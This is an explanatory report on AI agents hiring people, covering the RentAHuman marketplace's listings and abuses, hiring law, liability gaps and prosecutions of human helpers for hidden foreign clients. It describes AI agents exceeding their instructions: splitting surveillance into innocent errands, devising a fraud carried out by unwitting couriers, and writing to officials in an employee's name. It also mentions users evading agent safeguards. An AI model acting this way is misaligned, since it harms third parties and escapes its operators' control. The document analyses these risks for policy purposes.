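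An agent is most likely to need a person at the payment step. For a standard account, the software returns a link to a page where the agent's operator is meant to pay by card. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, a profile of the site's software, also lists payment in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar and a wallet with spending controls, which could let an agent pay by itself.

Workers also need a way to receive the money. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), an Iranian lawyer describes signing up and learning that tasks were not available in Iran. The lawyer points out that sanctions and weak banking systems shut out many of the people who would gain most from foreign income.

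### What buyers asked for

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analysed all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the marketplace launched. The listings offered 12,049 worker places, an average of 40 each. The average was high because some buyers wanted hundreds of people to do the same small task online.

RentAHuman's homepage showed 12,049 "total bounties" that day, which is exactly the number of places in the 303 visible listings. The homepage was therefore probably counting places in current listings, rather than all places since the launch, as Mehta and Deshkumar suggest. The "more than 11,000 job ads" that Semafor mentioned two days earlier were probably places as well, in which case the real number of ads was in the hundreds.

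The median price was $25 per worker, leaving out two joke listings at around a million dollars, and 37.5 percent of listings paid less than $10. The $25 figure mixes hourly rates with fixed prices for whole tasks, so it isn't a wage. It is the median for all listings, although the paper's abstract presents it as the cost of buying abusive services. The medians for the six kinds of abuse in the study range from $1 to $60.

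Few listings required a worker to be in a particular place. The study reports 14 on-site listings, or 8.3 percent, but 14 out of 303 is 4.6 percent. The larger figure is what remains after subtracting the 91.7 percent of listings that allowed remote work, and it would mean about 25 listings. Either count is a small sample of demand for physical work, although some "remote" tasks, such as photographing something nearby, also required physical action.

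### Who was posting

RentAHuman records how each listing reached the site. People or programs using a web browser posted 204, while 52 came through the API and 47 through MCP. Mehta and Deshkumar call the 99 API and MCP listings, 32.7 percent of the total, "programmatic".

A programmatic post may not come from an autonomous AI. Someone with an API key can write a short script that advertises the same job in twenty cities. Someone else can dictate an advertisement to a chatbot that only posts the text through MCP. The count can also miss agents, because one that operates a web browser looks like an ordinary user. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore treat 32.7 percent as a lower bound on programmatic activity, but hiring by autonomous agents could be far rarer.

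The listings showed several signs of automation. The median gap between programmatic posts was four minutes, compared with 34 minutes for posts through the website, and one account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Many titles were nearly identical. Some listings included instructions to send results to web addresses that a program could read. This is good evidence that software posted the listings, but a person may still have chosen the jobs.

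Some of the addresses could not have worked because they began with 127.0.0.1, which always refers to the computer using it. A worker who sent a result to one of them would have sent it to their own computer. Mehta and Deshkumar take these addresses as evidence of a closed loop without human review, but the addresses could equally have come from a developer's unfinished test.

The five busiest programmatic accounts posted 49 of the 99 listings. The programmatic share fell from roughly 39 percent in the launch week to 24 percent afterwards. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) reports that Liteplo has since said people who run or use AI agents post most of the tasks. It adds that the site relies on users to declare what they are. In February, the site's records labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including every one that used the API or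 MCP.

### Many applicants and few hires

The median listing drew 29 applications, and one drew 7,815. The study's totals are less reliable, because several of them contradict each other.

| Measure | One figure | Conflicting figure |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 50,953 in the text | 29,953 in a table |
| Share of places filled | 2.4% (295 of 12,049) | 0.8% in a table |
| On-site listings | 14, or 4.6% | 8.3%, or about 25 |
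| Abusive listings | 35 across the six classes | 51 in the test of screening rules |

The lower number of applications seems more reliable, because the table's figures for each channel add up to it and match its percentages. The two totals differ by exactly 21,000, which suggests a copying error. The fill rate, the share of advertised places that buyers filled, is harder to determine. A rate of 0.8 percent would mean about 96 filled places instead of 295. The paper also confuses places with listings when it says that 295 of the 303 listings were at least partly filled.

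Whichever figures are right, buyers turned away or ignored nearly everyone who applied. If they filled 295 places, there were 100 to 170 applications for each. RentAHuman had empty places even though people were applying for them, unlike the Census Bureau, which was short of trained people.

The fill rate per place understates the chance that someone with a single job would find a worker. About 50 of the 303 listings, or one in six, had a recorded hire. Nine of these, mostly social-media campaigns, account for 194 of the 295 filled places and still had places open. Another 39 had the status "assigned", and two of the 37 "completed" listings showed a filled place. More than half of the 303 listings were still open, so some may have found a worker later.

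The other 35 "completed" listings showed no filled places. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that many buyers got the work during the application stage and never paid for it. One of the two applied for a job following an Instagram page and sent a screenshot to show it was done, but was neither accepted nor paid. That was a single test of one cheap online task, and buyers might also close a listing because they found someone elsewhere or gave up, so the 35 listings can't show how common such cheating was. Getting a delivery for free this way would be harder, since few people would carry a parcel across a city before being accepted for the job.

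### Harmful listings and simple screening

Mehta and Deshkumar sort the abusive listings into six classes: account fraud, impersonation, information gathering, fake social-media activity, help getting past login checks, and misuse of referral bonuses. Together, the classes contain 35 listings, or 11.6 percent of the sample. The 51 listings in the screening test would make up 16.8 percent. Earlier research they cite found that about 30 percent of jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for human buyers, involved abuse, so a site for AI agents may not attract an unusually high share of abuse.

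Some of the labels are debatable. Seven of the 12 information-gathering listings asked people to phone an organisation, and the published example asked them to check its opening hours. Whoever posted these listings could have been preparing for something worse or correcting an online map. The two researchers labelled the listings separately and report an agreement score of 0.86, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they also report disagreeing on 24 listings, which would give a score of only about 0.72 if each researcher marked about one listing in six as abusive.

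Seven simple rules, which search for suspicious wording or for many places at a low price, flagged 52 listings. The researchers considered 51 of these abusive and one harmless. This probably overstates the rules' accuracy, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the listings, tested them on those same listings, and added two borderline cases to the abusive group after the rules had flagged them. A fair test would use listings posted later. Still, RentAHuman could have caught its most blatant listings with little effort, and Mehta and Deshkumar found no sign that it was screening anything in February.

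Screening listings one at a time can't catch a harmful project whose parts all look innocent. The JURIST commentary describes a hypothetical agent that splits the surveillance of one person into small errands for different workers, none of whom could recognise the purpose. Detecting such a project would be difficult because the marketplace would have to compare listings across accounts, and an agent can create several identities.

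### What happened to people who looked for work

Sign-ups grew very fast at first. In February, Futurism saw a claim of more than 470,000 "humans rentable", and the total passed 660,000 in March and 776,000 by July. In early December, RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles, so growth had almost stopped.

Many of those profiles may not represent separate people. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) summarises an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit. Researcher Christopher Helm downloaded 500,000 profiles from an unprotected database and found that more than 400,000 were duplicates. Two-thirds of the rest had no further details, which leaves at most about 33,000 profiles with details that could help a buyer choose. Artificial Studio sells AI tools and uses the story to promote them, so its account needs some caution.

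Helm also found that every profile showed zero bookings. Artificial Studio's conclusion that nobody had completed a job doesn't follow from this, because RentAHuman's software treats booking a worker directly and accepting an application as separate steps. Someone could therefore get work through a listing and still have no bookings. The filled places in Mehta and Deshkumar's data suggest that this happened, although a filled place doesn't prove that the person did the work.

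Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, tried to earn money on the site. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that he asked for only $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him. He then applied for jobs himself. One buyer never replied. An agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials, and when he hesitated, it sent ten messages in 24 hours. He also accepted a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each and took a taxi to collect them. The contact changed the meeting point during the ride, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. He earned nothing in two days, though he could perhaps have earned the $110, so the result doesn't mean that no paid work existed. Every job he tried was advertising for an AI startup.

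Landes's *Rent-a-Human* describes a more ordinary errand, in which a buyer offered $40 for collecting a parcel from a post office. The job remained undone even though 30 people applied, so finding someone willing was evidently not the obstacle.

Workers did complete some physical jobs. Wilkins, in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a...*, describes an agent called Lobsty Klawfman that offered $270 for releasing a lobster into the sea. According to its anonymous operators, the agent chose from about 70 candidates and made almost all the decisions. Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez, a content creator in Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, rented a dinghy in March 2026, released the lobster and posted pictures. The agent couldn't see them, so the operators had to tell it that the video did not show the moment of release. Alvarez complained that he had not been paid, but the agent and its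 operators said the money had been sent.

### The site in late 2026

By autumn a few more jobs had been finished, but they were no more useful than the earlier ones. iProfesional reports that someone in Porto earned €9 for walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes. In Budapest, someone earned $70 for two hours of holding a sign that said an AI had hired them. The buyer was a human artist, Peter Weiler, who was trying out the site for an art project.

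In early December, RentAHuman's homepage suggested hiring people to hold advertising signs, compare designs, test software and collect data. It gave the number of profiles but not the number of completed tasks. *RentAHuman*, the startup investor Y Combinator's profile of the company, lists a team of three and mentions recordings of household chores for training robots, photographs taken in shops, and an AI-managed laundromat. Data collection may be the most promising of these uses, because robotics companies need a lot of data and many people can collect it at home.

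The same profile says that the site reached $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. That money may not have come from buyers. According to Artificial Studio's summary, workers could pay $10 a month for "verification" and the promise of being shown to agents more often. Two thousand subscribers would account for the whole amount.

Identity checks remain light. An agent's account has a cryptographic key, which proves that two messages came from the same account but not who controls it. A card payment gives the payment company a name to trace, unless the card is stolen. RentAHuman's homepage advises buyers to check a worker's verification before choosing. It doesn't mention screening listings, so the company may still not screen them, or may do so without advertising it.

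### Applications, demand and finished work

The applications are good evidence that people will offer to work for an unfamiliar buyer on a site that openly advertises AI employers, but weaker evidence that they would turn up. An application takes a few minutes and isn't binding, and even the census lost many recruits who had gone as far as training. The data also don't show how many applicants had the right skills or lived near the 14 or 25 jobs that needed someone on site.

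Demand on RentAHuman has been much lower than supply. Many of the jobs that reporters describe promoted an AI company, an agent or RentAHuman itself, and a buyer who wants publicity may value a photograph of the job more than the work itself. If buyers posted many useful, paid errands, some of the idle applicants would probably take them at the usual price, as workers on Taskrabbit did when demand doubled. Nobody has tested this on RentAHuman by posting, say, 500 parcel collections in one week.

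The finished physical jobs in these reports each needed one person and little equipment, so they don't show whether agents can coordinate a crew or wait for a machine. Their small number is also a poor measure of how much physical work AI agents buy, because an agent can use the same businesses as everyone else, as Bengt did when it used Yelp to find someone to assemble the gym.

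## Law and prosecutions on who answers for hired work

When Bengt hired a stranger to assemble a gym, it paid from a bank account that Andon Labs had given it access to. The law relies on a person or company like Andon Labs being behind every payment, and it ties each stage of a lawful hire to someone who can be sued, fined or imprisoned. This works well when the buyer is honest and easy to find, but less well when the buyer hides abroad. Lawyers also disagree about what happens when software goes beyond its instructions.

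### The checkpoints in a lawful hire

Suppose the buyer of the laser cutter, who lives in another American city, now wants it running. The buyer needs to put an operator on the payroll for three months and hire an electrician to install a new circuit. The details vary by state, but the sequence is similar everywhere.

The buyer needs money in an account and the legal capacity to make a contract, which adults and companies have. A US bank must verify the identity of anyone who opens an account. If the customer is a company, the bank must normally also identify the people who own a quarter or more of it and at least one individual who controls it. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, requires a company to name an individual as its "responsible party" before it issues the number the company needs to run a payroll.

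Within three business days of the operator's first day, the employer must examine documents showing the operator's identity and right to work, and sign a form about them under penalty of perjury. It can have a representative do this but remains liable for that person's mistakes. The employer then withholds tax from each payment. Anyone who controls the company's payments and deliberately keeps the withheld tax can owe the full sum personally. Courts have also held managers personally liable for unpaid wages. Nearly every state makes employers insure their workers against injury, although Texas lets most private employers opt out.

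Hiring the electrician as an independent contractor removes most of these duties. A business only has to report the payments to the IRS, and since 2026 it doesn't have to do that if they total less than $2,000 in a year. But the job needs a licence and usually a permit. An electrical firm typically holds its licence through a named person who has passed the exams, and the city issues the permit to the property owner or a licensed contractor.

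| Checkpoint | Who answers for it in a direct hire | Who can take it on for a fee |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The adult or company that agrees to it | A contractor can sign with the crew, but the buyer still signs with the contractor |
| Bank account and identity check | The account holder, and for a company a named individual | A platform can check and pay workers, but the buyer still needs a way to pay |
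| Right to work | The employer | Staffing firm or contractor |
| Tax reporting | The employer, and sometimes whoever controls its payments | Staffing firm or contractor |
| Wages | The employer, and sometimes its managers | Staffing firm or contractor, though a client may share liability |
| Injury insurance | The employer | Staffing firm or contractor |
| Trade licence | The electrician and the firm's qualified person | Contractor |
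| Site permit | The property's owner or a licensed contractor | General contractor |

An inspector normally visits the workshop as part of the permit process, and this is the only step where an official looks at the physical work. The other checks establish who is responsible but reveal little about the buyer's purpose. Banks watch for suspicious payments, but a machine operator's wages look much the same whether the machine cuts shelf brackets or weapon parts.

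### Paying someone else to take on the duties

A gig platform takes on less responsibility for hired work than a staffing firm or a general contractor. Part of a staffing firm's mark-up pays for checking the operator's documents, withholding tax and buying insurance. A general contractor takes on more, since it gets the permit, hires licensed trades and runs the site.

Hiring through a staffing firm or contractor does not remove every legal duty. A staffing firm's client keeps some safety duties, and a property owner can still face a claim if the contractor turns out to have no insurance.

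For an AI agent, the main advantage of hiring a general contractor is that one contract replaces most of the checkpoints. The contractor still has to know who is paying, so that it can sue if payments stop. It also has a licence and a reputation to lose, so it has more reason than a gig worker to ask what an odd-looking building is for.

### Why an AI agent cannot be the employer

The law gives rights and duties to people and to organisations such as companies. An AI agent is neither, so Andon Labs formally employs the staff of its shop and café. For the same reason, an AI agent can't be a principal, the party an agent acts for and who may be held responsible for the agent's acts. Nor is it an agent in the legal sense, because the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses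 it.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person knew of the deal or reviewed it. The contract binds the person or company that used the software, so if Luna orders candles, Andon Labs owes the supplier the money.

Courts elsewhere have reached similar results. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer had known and intended when writing the software, and found no sign that he had meant to exploit a mistake.

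Those programs followed fixed rules or answered questions. An agent that decides on its own to hire a demolition crew would be a harder case for the principle, because its user might argue that nobody authorised the deal. If the user had given the agent a payment card and told it to get the site cleared, the crew would have a good argument that the user had authorised it.

### Companies with no human members

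Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2014 and 2015 that existing company law could give software something close to legal personality. A person sets up a limited liability company (LLC) as its only member and signs an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides. The person then resigns, but the company still exists and can own property, sign leases and hire people.

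Under a model law that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern argues that an operating agreement can override this rule, because it isn't on the model law's list of rules that an agreement may not change. He also suggests that two such companies could own each other, so that neither is ever without a member.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on the legal status of AI, thinks Bayern misreads the statutes. Legislators wrote them for businesses with owners, and a judge is unlikely to conclude that they made software a legal person by accident. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), agrees that the method could work but finds it alarming. LoPucki expects criminals to find such companies useful and doubts that states would ban them quickly, because states compete for company registrations.

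Scherer's prediction about judges seems more likely to me than Bayern's, if only because courts dislike results that nobody voted for.

Even a valid company of this kind would face the checkpoints described above. A bank and the IRS would each ask for an individual who controls it. British law is stricter and requires every company to have at least one human director. The program would need a person to be named in these roles, and that person would take on much of the risk that the structure was meant to remove.

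### New rules for platforms

About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The EU's Platform Work Directive tries to settle who employs them. *Zero for 27* (Thoughts of European, 2026), a blog post on the directive's slow progress, explains the central rule. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Governments adopted the directive in October 2024, with no votes against and only Germany abstaining.

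EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that all but four missed the date, and that unions fear some governments will use the change to weaken existing protections. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists the four as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three countries that had implemented it, with about half of the others still debating bills. Late governments risk fines, and until they implement the directive, couriers in their countries generally can't enforce it directly against a private company.

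Two other parts of the directive matter for a remote buyer. Platforms must declare work in the country where it takes place, even if they are based elsewhere, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). These declarations give investigators a local record. Workers can also have a human review important automated decisions, and only a human may suspend or close their accounts, so an AI agent could not run a European platform entirely by itself.

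The new duties fall on platforms, which can try to pass them on. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes how subcontracting in German food delivery leaves riders unsure who employs them. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's state governments, has asked for a law requiring delivery platforms to employ riders directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher support the proposal.

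Worldwide standards are at an earlier stage. The ILO adopted its convention on platform work on 12 June 2026 (Human Rights Watch, *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work*, 2026). *Historic victory for platform workers*, by the international transport unions' federation ITF, calls it the first binding international standard for such work. Governments still have to turn it into national law (B.T., *Global aftale skal sikre millioner i digitale job*, 2026).

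### Krook's criminal mastermind

Labour law decides who owes the worker wages and protection, while criminal law has to decide who is guilty when the work does harm. Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that AI agents could soon plan crimes and hire people to carry out the physical parts, and that in some cases nobody would be criminally responsible.

Krook's introduction sets out three scenarios. In the first, a user gives an agent a lawful goal, such as making money, and the agent commits a crime to reach it. In the second, nobody can identify the user, so nobody knows what the user wanted. In the third, a user instructs a team of agents, which pass the work down to hired people until no one can see the whole plan. The later analysis adds a user who deliberately gets around an agent's safeguards and a group of users who each give part of the instructions.

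Who is responsible for a crime carried out through hired people depends largely on what those people know. English law calls a person an innocent agent if someone else uses them to commit a crime and they lack the knowledge or intent that would make them guilty. Krook's example is an old poisoning case, *Saunders and Archer*. A husband gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The wife was not guilty because she didn't know about the poison, but the husband was guilty of murder even though he hadn't given the child the apple himself.

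The rule moves responsibility up the chain, but when the chain includes an AI agent, there may be nobody to hold responsible. Suppose an agent with a harmless instruction invents a fraud and hires a courier to deliver the letters. The courier is innocent, the user intended no crime, and the developer did not foresee one. The agent has no legal personality and, in law, no mind. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004, and considers it unjust to victims and a failure of deterrence.

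Krook proposes several reforms:

- Users and workers would be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of intent or carelessness, for risks that are common knowledge.
- Knowingly getting around an AI system's safeguards would become an offence.
- Developers would answer as companies for poor safety systems, and would be strictly liable for dangers to society as a whole.

Krook rejects punishing the AI itself, because a user could simply start a new copy.

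### How wide the gap is

To measure the gap, Krook asks whether the user, AI agent, developer and worker would be liable in each of the five scenarios. Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, ten depend on the facts and nine are no. The count exaggerates the problem, because five of the nine noes are for the AI agent, which can't be liable in any scenario, and only one person has to be guilty for someone to answer for a crime.

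The unknown user may well be guilty. As in any anonymous crime, the police do not know who the offender is, and a new liability rule would not help them find out.

Krook's account of English law is also out of date in places. It relies on a 1985 case under which people could be guilty of an accomplice's further crime if they foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that test in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence of intent. This widens the gap a little, because it is now harder to convict a user who merely foresaw that an agent might go too far. The Serious Crime Act 2007 narrows the gap, because someone who helps while believing that a crime will follow can be guilty even if it never happens. Krook writes that helpers go free in that case unless they encouraged the crime.

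In English law, people can be guilty of criminal damage they did not intend if they were reckless, meaning that they knew of a risk and unreasonably took it. Suppose a user has seen an agent confuse property boundaries before but still tells it to have a wall knocked down, and the agent sends a crew that demolishes the neighbour's wall instead. The crew made an honest mistake, but a prosecutor could argue that the user knowingly took the risk. The same argument would fail for theft or fraud, which require dishonesty.

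Negligence mostly leads to compensation, but gross negligence that kills someone can be manslaughter. Krook doubts that users can foresee what an autonomous agent will do, but expects unforeseeability to weaken as a defence as the risks become better known. It has already weakened for some operators. Andon Labs, for example, could hardly have called it unforeseeable when Mona wrote to officials in an employee's name for a second time.

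Some offences require no guilty mind. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect their workers and the public from the risks of the business as far as reasonably practicable, and an employer that is prosecuted must prove that it did so. If a company's agent sent an untrained crew onto a roof, the company could face an unlimited fine even if nobody meant any harm.

Krook's argument is more convincing for corporate crime. English law traditionally convicts a company of an offence that requires intent only if someone who counts as its controlling mind had that intent. Since 2023, a senior manager's guilt has been enough for economic crimes. Since September 2025, a large organisation can also be guilty of failing to prevent fraud by a person acting for it. American federal law can convict a company for the crimes of quite junior employees. But all these rules depend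 on a guilty human, and there may not be one if a company's AI agent devises a fraud and the people it hires know nothing about it.

Australian law offers a way round this. In a 2024 case that Krook cites, High Court judges attributed the results of a system, including the actions of automated processes, to the company whose senior people had authorised it. That approach seems better suited to AI agents than searching for one guilty employee.

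The remaining gap is therefore fairly narrow. It covers cases where an agent, given harmless instructions and showing no earlier warning signs, uses unsuspecting workers to commit a crime that requires intent or dishonesty. The victim may still be able to sue, but that helps only if the user or developer can pay, and it may be little comfort after a serious crime.

Strict liability for workers looks like the weakest of Krook's proposals. Couriers can't investigate every parcel, and if an honest delivery could give them a criminal record, they would charge more or stop working for strangers. Krook's related suggestion, that workers should take reasonable care when an AI asks for something plainly suspicious, is easier to defend. A worker who deliberately avoids asking questions may already be guilty, since courts can treat wilful ignorance as knowledge.

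### Hosts for hidden North Korean workers

The prosecutions that follow show how courts treat people who do physical work for a client they never meet, though in none of them was the hidden client an AI agent. Thousands of North Korean IT workers take remote jobs with foreign companies under other people's names, and their pay helps fund the North Korean government. American employers send each new employee a laptop, so the scheme needs people in the United States to receive the laptops and keep them running at home.

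Christina Chapman of Arizona did this for workers at 309 US companies, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). Investigators took more than 90 laptops from her home in October 2023, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. She also had to pay $176,850, which Fortune (2025) reports was what she had charged for her help.

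Kejia Wang managed a larger operation, supervising at least five other Americans who kept hundreds of computers in their homes, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The six received nearly $700,000 between them, while the scheme earned North Korea more than $5 million. The department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* lists two smaller hosts, Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, as the seventh and eighth sentenced in five months.

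Some people mainly lent their identities. *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Georgia, covers Alexander Travis, a serving soldier, and two Californians. All three identities had passed employers' vetting and banks' account checks, which confirmed that the names were real but not who would do the work.

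| Defendant | Role | Pay | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang | Managed the American hosts | Part of nearly $700,000 | 9 years |
| Christina Chapman | Hosted computers and handled wages | $176,850 | 8 years 6 months |
| Zhenxing Wang | Hosted computers | Part of nearly $700,000 | 7 years 8 months |
| Oleksandr Didenko | Sold stolen identities from Ukraine | Not stated | 5 years |
| Erick Prince | Hosted computers and supplied workers through his company | $89,000 | 18 months |
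| Matthew Knoot | Hosted computers | $15,100 | 18 months |
| Alexander Travis | Lent his identity and hosted a computer | At least $51,397 | 12 months |

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia reported Didenko's sentence in *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*. He also agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million.

A distant buyer could get a physical presence in the United States by paying helpers a small part of its income. Chapman's fee was about 1 percent of the $17 million her scheme brought in, Knoot's was about 6 percent of the wages that passed through his scheme, and the Wangs' group received about 14 percent of what North Korea earned.

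The penalties could be much larger than the pay. One of the Californians, Audricus Phagnasay, earned at least $3,450 and had to forfeit $681,926, almost 200 times as much. The three men's forfeitures total about $1.285 million, close to what employers had paid in salaries. The court evidently based the sums on what the scheme took in rather than on what each man kept.

The innocent agent rule did not help these defendants, because they pleaded guilty to fraud and related crimes that required them to know they were deceiving employers. Prosecutors did not have to prove that each one also knew the client was North Korean.

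Few of the people at the other end of these schemes have appeared in court. Eight of the Wangs' co-defendants were still at large in April 2026, and two North Koreans charged alongside Prince are fugitives.

### Arson for a distant client

In March 2024, men set fire to an east London warehouse that held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. The Crown Prosecution Service put the cost at around £1 million. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, commissioned the attack. According to *First case under the National Security Act 2023 concludes*, published by the barristers' chambers 6KBW, Wagner recruited Dylan Earl, Earl enlisted Jake Reeves, and Reeves found three men to carry out the attack.

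On 24 October 2025, the judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison and Reeves to 12, according to Hello Rayo's *Six jailed over Russian-backed arson attack on east London warehouse*. Euromaidan Press' *Six Britons get up to 23 years* lists nine years for Nii Mensah and a range of seven to 23 years. The 23 years includes six that Earl will spend under supervision after prison. LBC, a British radio station, reported from the court that the men who set the fire did it for money they never received.

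In *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025), the judge noted that no Russian national was exposed to discovery or capture. She also found that the arson had a terrorist connection whether or not the men knew of it. As in the American cases, not knowing the client's purpose was no defence, because anyone who sets fire to a warehouse knows it is a crime.

Penalties vary widely with the act and how far it got. In August 2026, a German court sentenced a Ukrainian to one year and three months for preparing sabotage, according to Radio Svoboda's *В Германии украинца осудили на год и 3 месяца за подготовку диверсий*. Euronews' *Ukrainian national convicted by German court over links to Russian sabotage plot* (2026) links the case to Russia.

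### Prevention, deterrence and blame

Court records contain only the cases that investigators found and could prove. They leave out hosts whom nobody noticed and workers who never learned that an innocent-looking errand was for a criminal. Prosecutors would rarely charge such workers, so convictions can't show how often the innocent agent rule matters. Known participants can be missing too. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse an American of running a company for one scheme but did not charge that person and gave no reason.

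Accountability prevents some harm before it happens. North Korean workers also applied to two US government agencies and mostly failed, perhaps because those employers check more thoroughly. An electrical inspector can stop a dangerous circuit from going live. Arrests can prevent further crimes. Earl and Reeves were also planning to burn down a restaurant and kidnap its owner, a critic of the Russian state. But checks work poorly when a real person lends someone else their name, and they barely affect jobs that need no permit, licence or employer. Some of the abusive listings on RentAHuman were only for a phone call.

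Deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to get caught. Suppose a helper earns a fee F, loses it if caught, and counts prison as an additional loss C. If p is the chance of being caught, a helper who cares only about money will refuse when p × C is greater than (1 − p) × F, or when p is above F/(F + C). If a year in prison counts as a loss of $60,000, Knoot's 18 months count as $90,000, and the job was not worth his $15,100 fee if the chance of being caught was above about one in seven. For Chapman, whose fee was much larger and sentence much longer, the threshold is about one in four.

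Nobody knows how likely a host is to be caught, because nobody can count the hosts who never were. Many helpers probably had no idea what sentence to expect. Punishment was also slow. Agents searched Knoot's home in August 2023, but he wasn't sentenced until May 2026.

The schemes have continued despite the sentences. In October 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions* (2026) reported charges against 14 people, two arrests and operations at more than 40 suspected sites in Texas. iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reports that researchers expect the disruption to be short-lived. The continued schemes show that enough people were still willing to do the work. They don't prove that deterrence has failed, since others may have turned the work down after reading about Chapman, and the statistics would not include them.

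The threat of punishment should work best on banks, staffing firms, contractors and platforms, which have licences, assets and future customers to lose. It also works on an AI agent's user or developer if investigators can identify them and they live somewhere with functioning courts. It works worst on a buyer abroad who needs only a few people with spare rooms, because the buyer can replace any helper who is convicted.
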